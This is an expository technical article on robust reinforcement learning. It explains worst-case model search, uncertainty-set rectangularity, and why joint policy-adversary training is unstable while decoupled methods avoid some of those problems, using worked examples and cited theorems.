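# Separating the search for the worst-case model from policy optimisation in robust reinforcement learning

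## The robust decision problem and its two nested optimisations

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that bring in as much reward as possible. The program usually practises in a simulator, but no simulator matches the real system exactly. Robust reinforcement learning looks for a way of making decisions that still performs well when the real system differs from the simulated one, within limits that the designer states beforehand. In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) give the example of a controller that is trained in simulation to stabilise an aircraft and must then handle aircraft of various shapes and masses, in various weather, without further training.

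The robust decision problem nests one optimisation inside another. The outer one searches for the best policy, and the inner one searches for the model on which that policy performs worst. Most algorithms work on both at once, while decoupled methods take them one at a time. How much this helps or hurts depends on how the two optimisations interact.

### Decisions under a known model

The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (such as a robot's possible positions), a set of actions, a reward for each step, a starting state and a transition model. The transition model, also called a transition kernel, gives the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

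A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so that every return to a state brings the same action, or the same lottery over actions. A history-dependent policy can also use everything that happened earlier. The usual score for a policy $\pi$ under a model $P$ is the discounted return,

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

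which is the expected sum of all rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one.

The value function $v^{\pi,P}(s)$ breaks this score down by state, giving the discounted return that the policy earns from state $s$ onwards. The Q-function $Q^{\pi,P}(s,a)$ breaks it down further by action, giving the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ first and following the policy after that. A program that has the best policy's Q-function can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

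When the transition model is fixed and does not react to the policy, the problem is a static MDP, the ordinary case for reinforcement learning. Its best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

The value of a state is thus the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, under the best action. Value iteration solves this equation by starting from any guess at $v$, computing the right-hand side for every state, using the results as the new guess, and repeating. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. It also proves that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, even among policies that remember the whole history.

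### A set of models instead of one

All of this assumes that $P$ is correct. In practice, $P$ is an estimate, often made by counting how many times each action led to each next state in a finite record. This estimate serves as the nominal model. A policy that is optimal for the nominal model may do badly under a slightly different one, because small errors in the transition probabilities can compound over many steps and affect the return.

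Robust reinforcement learning therefore replaces the single model with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which contains every transition model that the designer considers plausible. One construction that Grand-Clément describes puts an interval around each estimated probability and makes the interval narrower where the record holds more observations. The robust objective is then

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P).$$

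The inner minimisation is the worst-case search, which holds the policy fixed and finds the model in the set that gives it the lowest return. The outer maximisation is policy optimisation, which finds the policy whose lowest return is highest. That highest guaranteed return is the robust value. The order matters because the minimum is taken after the policy is chosen, and different policies can have different worst models. Researchers usually describe the minimisation as an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the model, although the real environment need not be hostile.

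If the set contains the true model with probability 95%, then with at least that probability the robust policy achieves at least the robust value on the real system.

Domain randomisation, a common alternative in robotics, draws models from a fixed distribution over the same set and trains the policy to maximise average return. A policy can therefore score well under domain randomisation while failing badly on a few models, whereas the robust objective measures only the return on the model where the policy does worst.

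Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, call the worst-case aim overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent, and they prefer an average over the set of models. This objection is strongest when the set is large and includes models that nobody seriously expects. Pessimism looks easier to justify when the set is narrow and built from good data, or when the controller's failure would kill people.

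The return is awkward to optimise directly over either the policy or the model, because it multiplies probabilities along a path. A path with two uncertain steps gives a product of two unknowns, and longer paths give higher-order products. The Bellman equation avoids this problem for the policy by treating one state at a time. Whether the worst-case search has a similar shortcut depends on the shape of the uncertainty set, and for some sets the search is NP-hard.

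### Rectangular and coupled sets

An uncertainty set is rectangular if the adversary can choose the next-state probabilities for each state-action pair independently of the others. Formally, the set is a Cartesian product of sets $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, each containing the allowed next-state distributions for one pair, so any combination of choices from these sets is an allowed model. Grand-Clément calls this property sa-rectangularity to distinguish it from a weaker version that requires independence between states but not between the actions within a state. Rectangular sets arise naturally when estimation errors are independent. If an engineer estimates the effect of each action in each state from a separate batch of trials, the error in one estimate does not help predict the error in another, and a separate margin around each estimate gives a rectangular set.

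In physical systems, the transition probabilities of different state-action pairs rarely vary independently. For example, a robot's mass might lie between 8 and 12 kilograms. A heavier robot accelerates more slowly under every motor command and from every position, so the mass fixes the probabilities of all state-action pairs together, which makes the uncertainty set coupled. Floor friction and the wind around a drone, which Nikulski and colleagues mention as sources of changing dynamics, often couple the probabilities in the same way. A rectangular set built from the same mass range would also contain models in which the robot weighs 12 kilograms on one floor tile and 8 on the next.

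### Static and dynamic adversaries

The problem must also specify when the adversary chooses. A static adversary picks one transition model before the first step and keeps it, as when a robot has an unknown but constant mass. A dynamic adversary may pick again at every step, which would suit gusts of wind better than an unknown mass. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) writes the dynamic adversary's choice as a sequence of models $(P_0,P_1,\ldots)$, all from the same uncertainty set.

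An example from Grand-Clément illustrates the difference. The start state has two actions. One leads to a good state with reward 1, the other to a bad state with reward 0, and both states lead back to the start. The uncertainty set contains two models, which differ in which action is the good one. Against a static adversary, the best stationary policy chooses each action with probability 1/2 at every visit, and its expected discounted return is about 2.37 for $\gamma=0.9$. A history-dependent policy can choose at random on the first visit, observe which state follows, and take the good action from then on, which guarantees an expected return of about 4.29. If the adversary could swap the two actions before each choice, the outcome of the first visit would not help the policy choose on the second, and randomising at every visit would again be optimal.

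So memory can help against a static adversary, because the policy can learn during the episode which model it faces. Much work in robust reinforcement learning, including that of Zouitine and colleagues, gives up this advantage by considering only stationary policies. With this restriction, static and dynamic adversaries are equivalent for rectangular sets.

### The robust Bellman equation

For a rectangular set, the Bellman equation needs just one change. In place of the known distribution over next states stands the worst distribution that the set allows for that state and action:

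$$v(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

This is the robust Bellman equation, which *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* credits to Nilim and El Ghaoui and to Iyengar, who published it in the mid-2000s. Its solution is the robust value from each starting state. Rectangularity allows the minimum to be taken inside the equation, separately for each action, because the adversary can make one action worse without affecting any other. The search over whole models therefore splits into one small search per state-action pair. If each $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is also closed, some deterministic stationary policy attains the robust value. The coin-toss example is not rectangular, since the model that worsens one action improves the other, and its best stationary policy has to randomise.

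Coupling across states is a more serious problem because the robust policy's choice in one state can then depend on where else the process might have started, which no equation that treats the states one by one can express. Grand-Clément constructs an MDP in which a single parameter governs the transitions out of two states, with low values worse in one state and high values worse in the other. If the process always starts in one of these states, the robust policy always takes one particular action there. If the process is equally likely to start in either state, the robust policy takes that action in the same state only half the time.

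Robust value iteration solves the equation for rectangular sets in the same way that value iteration solves the ordinary one. It starts with a guess at $v$ and improves it in repeated sweeps over all the states. To update a state, it finds, for each action, the distribution in $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ that minimises the bracketed sum. It then sets the state's new value to that of the best action under these worst-case distributions. Each sweep again multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$.

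All the extra computation comes from the minimisations. A problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions needs 10,000 of them per sweep. With $\gamma=0.99$, guaranteeing that the error falls to a thousandth of its initial value takes 688 sweeps, or almost 6.9 million minimisations. The algorithm has to repeat them in every sweep because the worst distribution depends on the current estimate of $v$, which changes each time. Every update therefore alternates between the worst-case search and policy optimisation.

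### A two-action example

A much smaller problem, in which the process ends after one decision, is enough to follow the methods by hand. Success pays 1 and failure pays 0, so an action's expected return is its probability of success. Action A succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, action B with a probability between 0.2 and 0.9, and the adversary sets the two probabilities independently. A transition model is therefore a pair of numbers $(p_A,p_B)$, and the uncertainty set is literally a rectangle.

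The robust Bellman equation takes the larger of the two actions' minimum values. The minimum is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, so the robust value is 0.5, and action A achieves it. Mixing the actions does not help, because a policy that takes A with probability $x$ can guarantee $0.5x+0.2(1-x)$, which is highest at $x=1$. The calculation does not use the upper ends of the ranges, which are the same for both actions.

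The worst-case search does not have a unique answer. For the policy that always takes A, the lowest return is 0.5, and every model with $p_A=0.5$ produces it, whatever the value of $p_B$, since the policy never tries B. The search could correctly return either $(p_A, p_B) = (0.5, 0.2)$, under which A is the better action, or $(0.5, 0.9)$, under which B is better by 0.4.

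## What makes joint training of policy and adversary difficult

Suppose that in the two-action example the search returns the model (0.5, 0.9) for the policy that always takes A. A learner that adapts to this model switches to B. The worst models for B have $p_B=0.2$ and any value of $p_A$, so the search may correctly return (0.9, 0.2), and the learner switches back to A. This cycle can repeat forever, even though the search and the learner each respond correctly to the other. The policy then takes B in every second round, and B guarantees only 0.2.

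Joint training works in this way, although usually in smaller steps. The adversary changes the model to lower the current policy's return, and the policy changes to raise its return under the new model. These updates repeat, either in turns or at the same time. The process is meant to settle at a saddle point, a pair of policy and model from which neither side gains by changing alone. If a saddle point exists, its policy attains the robust value. Reaching it is difficult because each side improves against an opponent that is about to change.

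### Spiralling away from a saddle point

The problem appears even when the policy has a single parameter $x$, the adversary has a single parameter $y$, and the return is $xy$. The policy is trained to maximise the return and the adversary to minimise it. The saddle point is $(0,0)$, because when either parameter is zero, changing the other does not affect the return.

In deep reinforcement learning, both sides usually follow the gradient, the direction in which the return changes fastest. The gradient of $xy$ is $y$ for the policy and $x$ for the adversary, so simultaneous steps of size $\eta$ give

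$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\eta y,\qquad y_{\text{new}}=y-\eta x.$$

With $\eta=0.5$ and a start at $(1,0)$, the first four steps are:

| Step | $x$ | $y$ | Distance from the saddle point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −1.375 | 1.40 |
| 4 | −0.4375 | −1.5 | 1.56 |

The adversary makes $y$ negative because $x$ is positive. The policy then lowers $x$ to raise the product. By the fourth step $x$ is negative too, so the product is positive again and the adversary has to reverse direction. With step size $\eta$, every step multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by exactly $1+\eta^2$, so the pair spirals outwards. Smaller steps only slow the spiral. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance still grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. If the two sides take turns instead, the outward drift stops for step sizes below 2, but the pair then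 circles the saddle point without getting closer.

Taking turns can also be worse than updating simultaneously. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) considers the return $y^2-x^2+\alpha xy$, with each side moving all the way to its best response. The best $x$ is $\alpha y/2$ and the best $y$ is $-\alpha x/2$, so alternating between them diverges for $\alpha>2$. At $\alpha=3$, starting from $y=1$ gives $x=1.5$, then $y=-2.25$, $x\approx-3.4$ and $y\approx5.1$. Small simultaneous steps converge if the step size $\eta$ is below 4/13, because the squared terms pull both $x$ and $y$ towards zero. The right update rule therefore depends on the shape of the return, which nobody knows beforehand for a neural-network policy.

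### An adversary that applies forces

The best-known form of joint training is robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* by Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017). It is based on the idea that a modelling error acts like an extra force. Unexpectedly high friction, for instance, resembles a push against the direction of motion at the points of contact. RARL therefore trains a second program, the adversary, to push the simulated robot. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the adversary applies a two-dimensional force to the foot, and on a pendulum balanced on a cart it pushes the pendulum's centre. The adversary is dynamic, meaning that it observes the state and picks a new force at every step. Its reward is the negative of the policy's.

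Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the adversary first stays fixed while the policy is updated a number of times, each time on a new batch of simulated episodes. Then the policy stays fixed while the adversary is updated. Pinto and colleagues decided against using one fixed adversary throughout because the policy could overfit to that adversary's actions.

They reported higher average returns than ordinary training on four simulated robots, with less variation between runs, so joint training can work. But they also warned that very large forces bias the sampled episodes and make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can prevent the policy from ever succeeding. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, add that for systems which are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn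 than a stable controller. The adversary then improves faster than the policy, which has few successes to learn from.

Some later methods restrain the adversary through its objective. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) divides the accumulated cost by the accumulated squared size of the disturbances, so the adversary gains from a larger disturbance only if the cost grows faster than the square of the disturbance's size. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) uses entropy regularisation, which favours random behaviour. Training against an entirely random adversary is an ordinary maximisation problem, but the policy it produces is less robust. A fully rational adversary would give the most robust policy, if training could find it.

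### Data from an adversary that has since changed

Many algorithms for continuous control use a critic, a learned estimate of the Q-function. In joint training, the correct estimate depends on the adversary. If the adversary switches from pushing the robot left to pushing it right, the critic's estimates and any stored data still describe the old system. RARL collects new episodes for every update, which keeps old transitions out of each batch, but the policy still carries over what it learned against earlier adversaries. Tanabe and colleagues argue that this changing environment would keep RARL unstable even if each side stopped its updates early to avoid the divergence described above.

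M2TD3 lets the adversary choose the simulator's parameters $\omega$, such as a mass or a friction coefficient, instead of applying forces. The adversary is static because these parameters stay constant during an episode. The critic takes $\omega$ as an additional input, so its estimate $Q(s,a,\omega)$ can vary with $\omega$.

The algorithm draws a value of $\omega$ at the start of each episode and stores it with every transition from that episode. It updates the critic on a random sample of the stored transitions. At regular intervals, it updates the policy with a gradient step that raises the critic's estimate, and the current guess at the worst $\omega$ with a step that lowers it. Because each transition is stored with its own $\omega$, data recorded with an 8-kilogram robot remain valid evidence about 8-kilogram robots after the adversary switches to heavier ones. The critic still has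 to adapt to a changing policy, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The draws of $\omega$ cover the whole range at first and then concentrate around the suspected worst values. The broad coverage early on matters because a critic trained on only part of the range cannot reliably locate the worst parameter.

In experiments by Tanabe and colleagues, a version of M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than an adapted RARL on all 19 tasks when both used the same underlying learning algorithm. They attribute the gap to how the policy and adversary are optimised. That is plausible, but M2TD3 also changed the critic's input, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

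### Stationary points that are not saddle points

Even if joint training converges, it may not reach a saddle point, where neither the policy nor the adversary can improve by any change. It may stop at a stationary point where no small change helps either of them but a larger one would. Suppose that, on the robot of uncertain mass, the current policy earns a return of 60 at 8 kilograms, 90 at 10 and 40 at 12. An adversary that starts at 9 kilograms and follows the gradient downhill ends at 8. The policy then trains on light robots and never on heavy ones, where it does worst.

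Sometimes no saddle point exists. Suppose a controller is tuned for a mass $\theta$, and its return is $-(\theta-m)^2$ when the robot's actual mass is $m$, which can be anywhere from 8 to 12. The robust choice is $\theta=10$, which guarantees a return of at least $-4$. The worst masses for this choice are 8 and 12, but neither forms a saddle point with it. If the adversary chooses 12, the policy can improve its return by moving $\theta$ towards 12, and the adversary can then lower the return by switching to 8.

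M2TD3 deals with both difficulties by keeping several candidates for the worst $\omega$, five in its main version. The policy trains against whichever candidate gives the lowest estimated return, and the algorithm updates only that candidate. If the candidates are 8 and 12 kilograms, for example, tuning the controller away from 10 lowers its return on one of them, and training against that candidate pushes the controller back. The algorithm replaces a candidate with a random draw if it gets too close to another or is hardly ever the worst. On a pendulum of unknown mass, going from five candidates to one lowered the average worst-case return from 822 to 577, although both figures have standard errors above 100.

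A mixed strategy achieves the same thing with probabilities. If the adversary draws 8 or 12 kilograms with equal chance, the controller's expected return is

$$-\tfrac12(\theta-8)^2-\tfrac12(\theta-12)^2,$$

which is highest at $\theta=10$, where it equals $-4$. Neither side can now gain by changing alone, so allowing the adversary to randomise has created a saddle point. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) looks for such mixtures by sampling. Langevin dynamics adds noise to the gradient steps, so that the parameters wander over a distribution instead of settling on one value.

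*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) replaces the single adversary with a population. Zouitine and colleagues explain that the policy then has to withstand a range of disturbances, so training is less likely to stop at a stationary point that is not a saddle point. The drawback is that training more adversaries takes more computation. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) note that even adding a second learning agent roughly doubles the computation. They were discussing adversaries that falsify the policy's observations, but a learned adversary that changes the transitions needs the same kind of training.

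### Instability in linear control

In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) showed that RARL's alternating updates can destabilise a system even without neural networks or noisy data. They studied linear systems with quadratic costs, one of the best-understood settings in control theory, and gave the algorithm exact gradients. Under standard conditions, every stationary point in this setting is an equilibrium, so the instability does not come from training converging to the wrong point.

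Their example has a single state $s_t$, the deviation from a target, which the controller should keep near zero:

$$s_{t+1}=2.7\,s_t-0.45\,u_t-0.15\,w_t.$$

The controller sets $u_t=-Ks_t$ and the adversary sets $w_t=-Ls_t$, so each step multiplies the deviation by $2.7+0.45K+0.15L$. The system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The controller minimises the sum of $s_t^2+u_t^2-2.0736\,w_t^2$, where the last term penalises the adversary for using force.

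Suppose training starts at $K=-4.6$ and $L=0$. The factor is 0.63, so deviations die out and the controller looks like a reasonable starting point. But once the adversary starts updating, $L$ rises past about 2.47, where the factor reaches 1 and the system becomes unstable. The adversary's problem has no solution for this controller. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the initial controller must be robustly stabilising, roughly meaning that it keeps the system stable even against the worst disturbance.

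That condition is not sufficient either. The next experiment started from $K=-6.6$, which satisfies it, and allowed 100 updates per side. The adversary converged to $L\approx-2.56$, but when the controller then adapted to this fixed adversary, it moved towards instability. This happened because the penalty on the adversary's force is subtracted from the total cost. At $L=-2.56$ the penalty is about $13.6\,s_t^2$ per step, while the deviation itself costs only $s_t^2$. Once $K$ has risen above about −3.5, the cost of the controller's own effort no longer makes up the difference, so every deviation lowers the total cost and the controller does best by letting deviations persist.

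Their remedy is to solve the adversary's problem completely in an inner loop for each controller, then update the controller by one small step. They proved that this converges to the equilibrium if the initial controller is robustly stabilising and the steps are small enough. The exact failures may not carry over to RARL's simulated robots, because the adversary in the linear example is penalised for its force but has no upper limit on it. But the failures occurred even with exact gradients and no bad stationary points, which are better conditions than any deep-learning method can expect.

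### Several adversary updates per policy update

Other methods also give the adversary more training than the policy, without solving the adversary's problem exactly. In *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024) use a neural network as the adversary. It shifts the predictions of a learned nominal model towards next states with low value, while a penalty keeps it close to the nominal model. In each round, they train this network until it stops improving, and only then train the policy on its predictions. On Hopper, the network learned to make the torso rotate faster and the leg joints more slowly, which makes the robot harder to control.

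In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) update the adversary four times for every policy update. The policy decides each month whether a simulated patient with metastatic prostate cancer receives the drug abiraterone. The adversary chooses among 32 versions of the tumour's dynamics, which differ in how fast the cells grow and how strongly drug-sensitive cells hold back resistant ones. Its choice takes effect with a set probability, and otherwise the version is picked at random.

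With that probability at 25% in both training and testing, the robust policy kept simulated patients free of progression for an average of 46.6 months, compared with 39.1 months for a policy trained without an adversary. When the tumour followed the nominal model, the robust policy averaged 48.8 months, only 1.6 months less than the other policy's 50.4. The results of its three training runs differed by at most 0.1 months in the 25% test, which makes serious instability unlikely. Against an adversary that had full control every month, their results ranged from 21.5 to 25.2 months.

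Joint training can be quite stable on a problem of this size, with one yes-or-no decision a month and 32 models to choose from. It is unclear whether the ratio is responsible for this stability, because Xie and colleagues trained all their robust policies with it.

To test a finished policy, they froze it and trained a new adversary against it for 2,000 updates. They describe the result as an upper estimate of the policy's guaranteed return, since a better adversary might push the return lower. This caution seems justified, because Andam and colleagues found that the training settings that produce the strongest adversary against one policy often produce a weak one against another.

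### Holding one side fixed

This test is a worst-case search in the decoupled sense, because the policy stays fixed during the adversary's search. Decoupled methods do the same during training, then hold the model fixed while a policy learns. The policy is therefore trained on a static MDP rather than against an opponent that reacts to it. Data from the start and end of a training run describe the same system, and any ordinary algorithm can be used with whatever guarantees it has. The spiral in the $xy$ example cannot arise, because it requires $x$ and $y$ to keep changing in response to each other's updates.

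A decoupled method can still cycle between rounds. The learner described at the start, which switched between A and B, also trained on one fixed model at a time, and it cycled because each round of training ignored the earlier models. To avoid this, a decoupled method has to keep earlier models in use or choose more carefully among models that are equally bad for the policy.

The minimisation also remains difficult when the policy is fixed. The search can then start from many points, or try every model in a small set, without its target shifting. But the return can still have several local minima, and a search that settles at 8 kilograms misses the worse result at 12. Zouitine and colleagues call solving this minimisation accurately enough a bottleneck of their own decoupled method.

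## Why a fixed worst model can stand in for a reacting adversary

A decoupled method trains each policy on one fixed model at a time, while a dynamic adversary can switch models at every step. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, switching gains the adversary nothing against a stationary policy, because some fixed model is as bad for that policy as any sequence of models. A related theorem lets the designer find the robust value by searching over models instead of policies. These results don't guarantee a robust policy, however, because the worst model can have several optimal policies and a policy can have several worst models.

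### The adversary's own decision process

Iyengar proved the equivalence of the two adversaries in 2005. Zouitine and colleagues, who build on it, cite it as his Lemma 3.3. For a rectangular set $\mathcal{P}$ and stationary policies $\pi$,

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P_0,P_1,\ldots\in\mathcal{P}}R\big(\pi,(P_0,P_1,\ldots)\big)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P).$$

On the left the adversary chooses a new model at every step, and on the right it chooses once. The proof shows that the two minima are equal for each stationary policy.

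Once the policy $\pi$ is fixed, only the adversary has decisions left to make, and its decision problem is an MDP with the same states as the original. In state $s$, the adversary's action is to choose a next-state distribution $p_{s,a}$ from $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ for each action $a$ that the policy might take. The process then moves to $s'$ with probability $\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,p_{s,a}(s')$, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's expected reward.

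Since $\pi$ is stationary, the adversary faces an MDP that does not change over time. Such an MDP has an optimal strategy that is stationary and deterministic. This strategy picks one distribution for each state-action pair and keeps it, so it amounts to a transition model. Because $\mathcal{P}$ is rectangular, it contains this model whichever distributions the adversary combines, so a static adversary could have chosen the same model before the first step.

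A short calculation confirms this. Let $v$ solve the adversary's Bellman equation, written in terms of the policy's return:

$$v(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

Whatever distributions a dynamic adversary picks at step $t$, the expected reward plus $\gamma v(s_{t+1})$ is at least $v(s_t)$, because $v(s_t)$ already uses the minimum. Applying this inequality $T$ times gives

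$$v(s_0)\le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^T v(s_T)\Big].$$

The last term vanishes as $T$ grows, so no sequence of models can give a return below $v(s_0)$. The single model made up of the minimising distributions gives exactly this return.

Suppose a machine earns 1 on every day that it starts in working order and nothing on other days. The adversary sets the daily chance of a breakdown between 0.1 and 0.3, and of a repair between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst fixed choice is 0.3 for breakdown and 0.4 for repair. With $\gamma=0.9$, a working machine is then worth 6.30 and a broken one 4.93. The difference of 1.37 is the same every day, so the adversary has the same reason to choose 0.3 on day 50 as on day 1.

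Grand-Clément gives the current form of the theorem. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and an uncertainty set that is closed so that a worst model exists. The set does not have to be convex, so it may leave out mixtures of its members. If the set is rectangular, an adversary who sees the policy's action before choosing has no advantage over one who has to choose before seeing even the current state.

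### When switching models does help

The proof fails if the policy has memory, because the adversary's decision process then changes with what the policy remembers. In the coin-toss example, where the good action differs between the two models, a dynamic adversary can wait until the policy has learned from its first visit and then swap the two actions. The policy then reaches the bad state on every later visit, and its return falls from 4.29 to 0.45, below the 2.37 it could get by tossing a coin every time. Neural networks that carry information from one step to the next have memory in this sense, as do policies that keep learning after deployment.

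A time limit causes a milder version of the same problem. On the last step, the adversary does best by withholding the immediate reward. Earlier, it may do better to allow a small reward to keep the process away from a larger one, so its best choice in a given state depends on how many steps remain. The designer can restore the theorem by making the remaining time part of the state, but a "fixed" model can then have different probabilities for the same physical situation at different times. Discounting usually makes this effect tiny. At $\gamma=0.99$, cutting episodes off after 1,000 steps changes the return by less than 0.005% of its largest possible size.

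Coupling matters much more, because the adversary's best stationary strategy in a coupled set may combine distributions that no single model in the set contains. Grand-Clément's example has two states and one action, and gives a reward of 1 whenever the process stays in the same state. Under one model, both states lead to the first state. Under the other, both lead to the second. The uncertainty set contains these two models and all their mixtures. A dynamic adversary can alternate between the two models so that the process changes state at every step, which gives a return of 0. A static adversary must use one mixture throughout, so the process sometimes stays in the same state. With $\gamma=0.9$, the lowest return this adversary can force is about 4.99.

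A fixed model in which each state leads to the other would also give 0, but the coupling rules it out because it combines one transition from each of the two original models. Grand-Clément proves that, in general, facing a dynamic adversary who sees the state and action before choosing is equivalent to facing a static adversary who chooses from a larger set, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. For the robot of uncertain mass, this larger set includes models in which its mass changes from one floor tile to the next.

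So with a coupled set, the designer has to decide which adversary is realistic. If the mass is unknown but constant, the static problem on the original set is the right one, because a dynamic adversary would make the policy guard against changes in mass that cannot occur. If the wind is uncertain and changes during an episode, a search over fixed models can greatly overstate what the policy guarantees.

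### Searching for the model whose best policy earns least

The lemma takes the policy as given. Decoupled training also needs a result about the best policy, and this is the saddle-point theorem:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\max_{\pi}R(\pi,P).$$

The left side is the robust value, where the policy is fixed first and the adversary responds. On the right side, the adversary fixes a model first and the policy is optimised for that model. For any uncertainty set, the left side is at most the right side, because choosing second is never a disadvantage. The two sides are equal exactly when a saddle point exists.

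Grand-Clément credits Nilim and El Ghaoui, and also Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), with the proof for the weaker form of rectangularity, which requires independence only between states. The textbook minimax theorems do not apply directly, because they require the return to be roughly convex in the model and roughly concave in the policy, and in general it is neither.

For rectangular sets the proof is nevertheless short. Let $v^*$ be the solution of the robust Bellman equation. For each state-action pair, choose the distribution in $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ that minimises

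$$\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v^*(s')\big].$$

Together these distributions form a model $P^*$, which belongs to $\mathcal{P}$ because the set is rectangular. Under $P^*$, the robust Bellman equation becomes the ordinary one, with the same solution $v^*$. The best policy for $P^*$ therefore achieves the robust value, so the right side of the theorem cannot exceed the left.

$P^*$ is not the worst model for every policy. It depends on $v^*$, and a policy that does badly for other reasons may have a different worst model. The proof also doesn't make $P^*$ easier to find, since anyone who already knows $v^*$ has solved the robust problem.

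The theorem does allow a different search, for the model whose own best policy earns least. Each model $P$ has a best achievable return $\max_\pi R(\pi,P)$, which an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can estimate, and the robust value is the lowest of these returns. The best return under any model is therefore an upper bound on the robust value, while any policy's return under its own worst model is a lower bound. In the two-action example, training on the model (0.8, 0.3) shows that the robust value is at most 0.8, and training on (0.5, 0.2) lowers the bound to 0.5. The policy that always takes A has a worst-case return of 0.5, which equals the upper bound, so that policy must be robust. Zouitine and colleagues base their incremental algorithm on this kind of search.

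The upper bound also holds for coupled sets, but it may stay above the robust value whichever model is chosen. In the earlier example of a controller tuned for a particular mass, the best controller for any known mass earns 0. Every mass between 8 and 12 kilograms therefore gives an upper bound of 0, while the robust value is −4. Because all these masses tie, a search for the model whose best policy earns least could return a controller tuned for 8 kilograms, which earns −16 on a 12-kilogram robot.

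### Gaps in the set and policies with memory

A closed rectangular set always has a saddle point, even if it is not convex. If the uncertainty is independent only between states, the theorem also requires convexity. In the coin-toss example, the uncertainty affects only one state, so this independence holds, but the set is not convex because it contains two models and none of their mixtures. If the adversary commits to a model first, the policy can be chosen to take the good action, which earns 4.74 under either model. The best stationary policy guarantees only 2.37. Training on either model produces a policy that always takes that model's good action and earns nothing under the other model.

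Adding the mixtures closes the gap. In the model halfway between the two, both actions lead to the good state with probability 1/2, so no policy can earn more than 2.37. The value of the best stationary policy does not change, because that policy never earns less against a mixture than against the worse of the two original models.

The mixtures also remove the benefit of memory. Under the halfway model, the agent learns nothing useful about later visits from the first. Memory is also no help whenever the saddle-point theorem applies, because the worst model $P^*$ is a static MDP in which no policy, with or without memory, can achieve a return above the robust value. A policy's guaranteed return is at most its return under $P^*$, so it cannot exceed the robust value either.

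Zouitine and colleagues warn that the best policy against a static adversary may need memory, and that finding it is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. But Grand-Clément's theorems show that if the set of models is rectangular and closed, or closed and convex with independence between states, some stationary policy is optimal even among policies with memory. The hardness result concerns sets outside these conditions, and it applies even with only two fixed models if the policy may use its whole history and has to do well under both.

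Restricting a decoupled method to stationary policies therefore does not reduce performance under these conditions. It may reduce performance considerably for a robot of unknown but constant mass, because a policy with memory could work out the mass from the robot's first movements and adjust.

### A worst model with several optimal policies

Finding the model whose best policy earns least gives the robust value, but not always a robust policy. In the two-action example, the best policy under the model $(p_A,p_B)$ earns the larger of $p_A$ and $p_B$. This is lowest, at 0.5, when $p_A=0.5$ and $p_B$ is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, so a search could correctly stop at (0.5, 0.5).

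A and B both earn 0.5 in that model, exactly the robust value, so both are optimal there and an ordinary algorithm may return either. The training results would not show which one is safe. A guarantees 0.5 on every model in the set, but B guarantees only 0.2. B and (0.5, 0.5) do not form a saddle point, because (0.5, 0.5) is not B's worst model.

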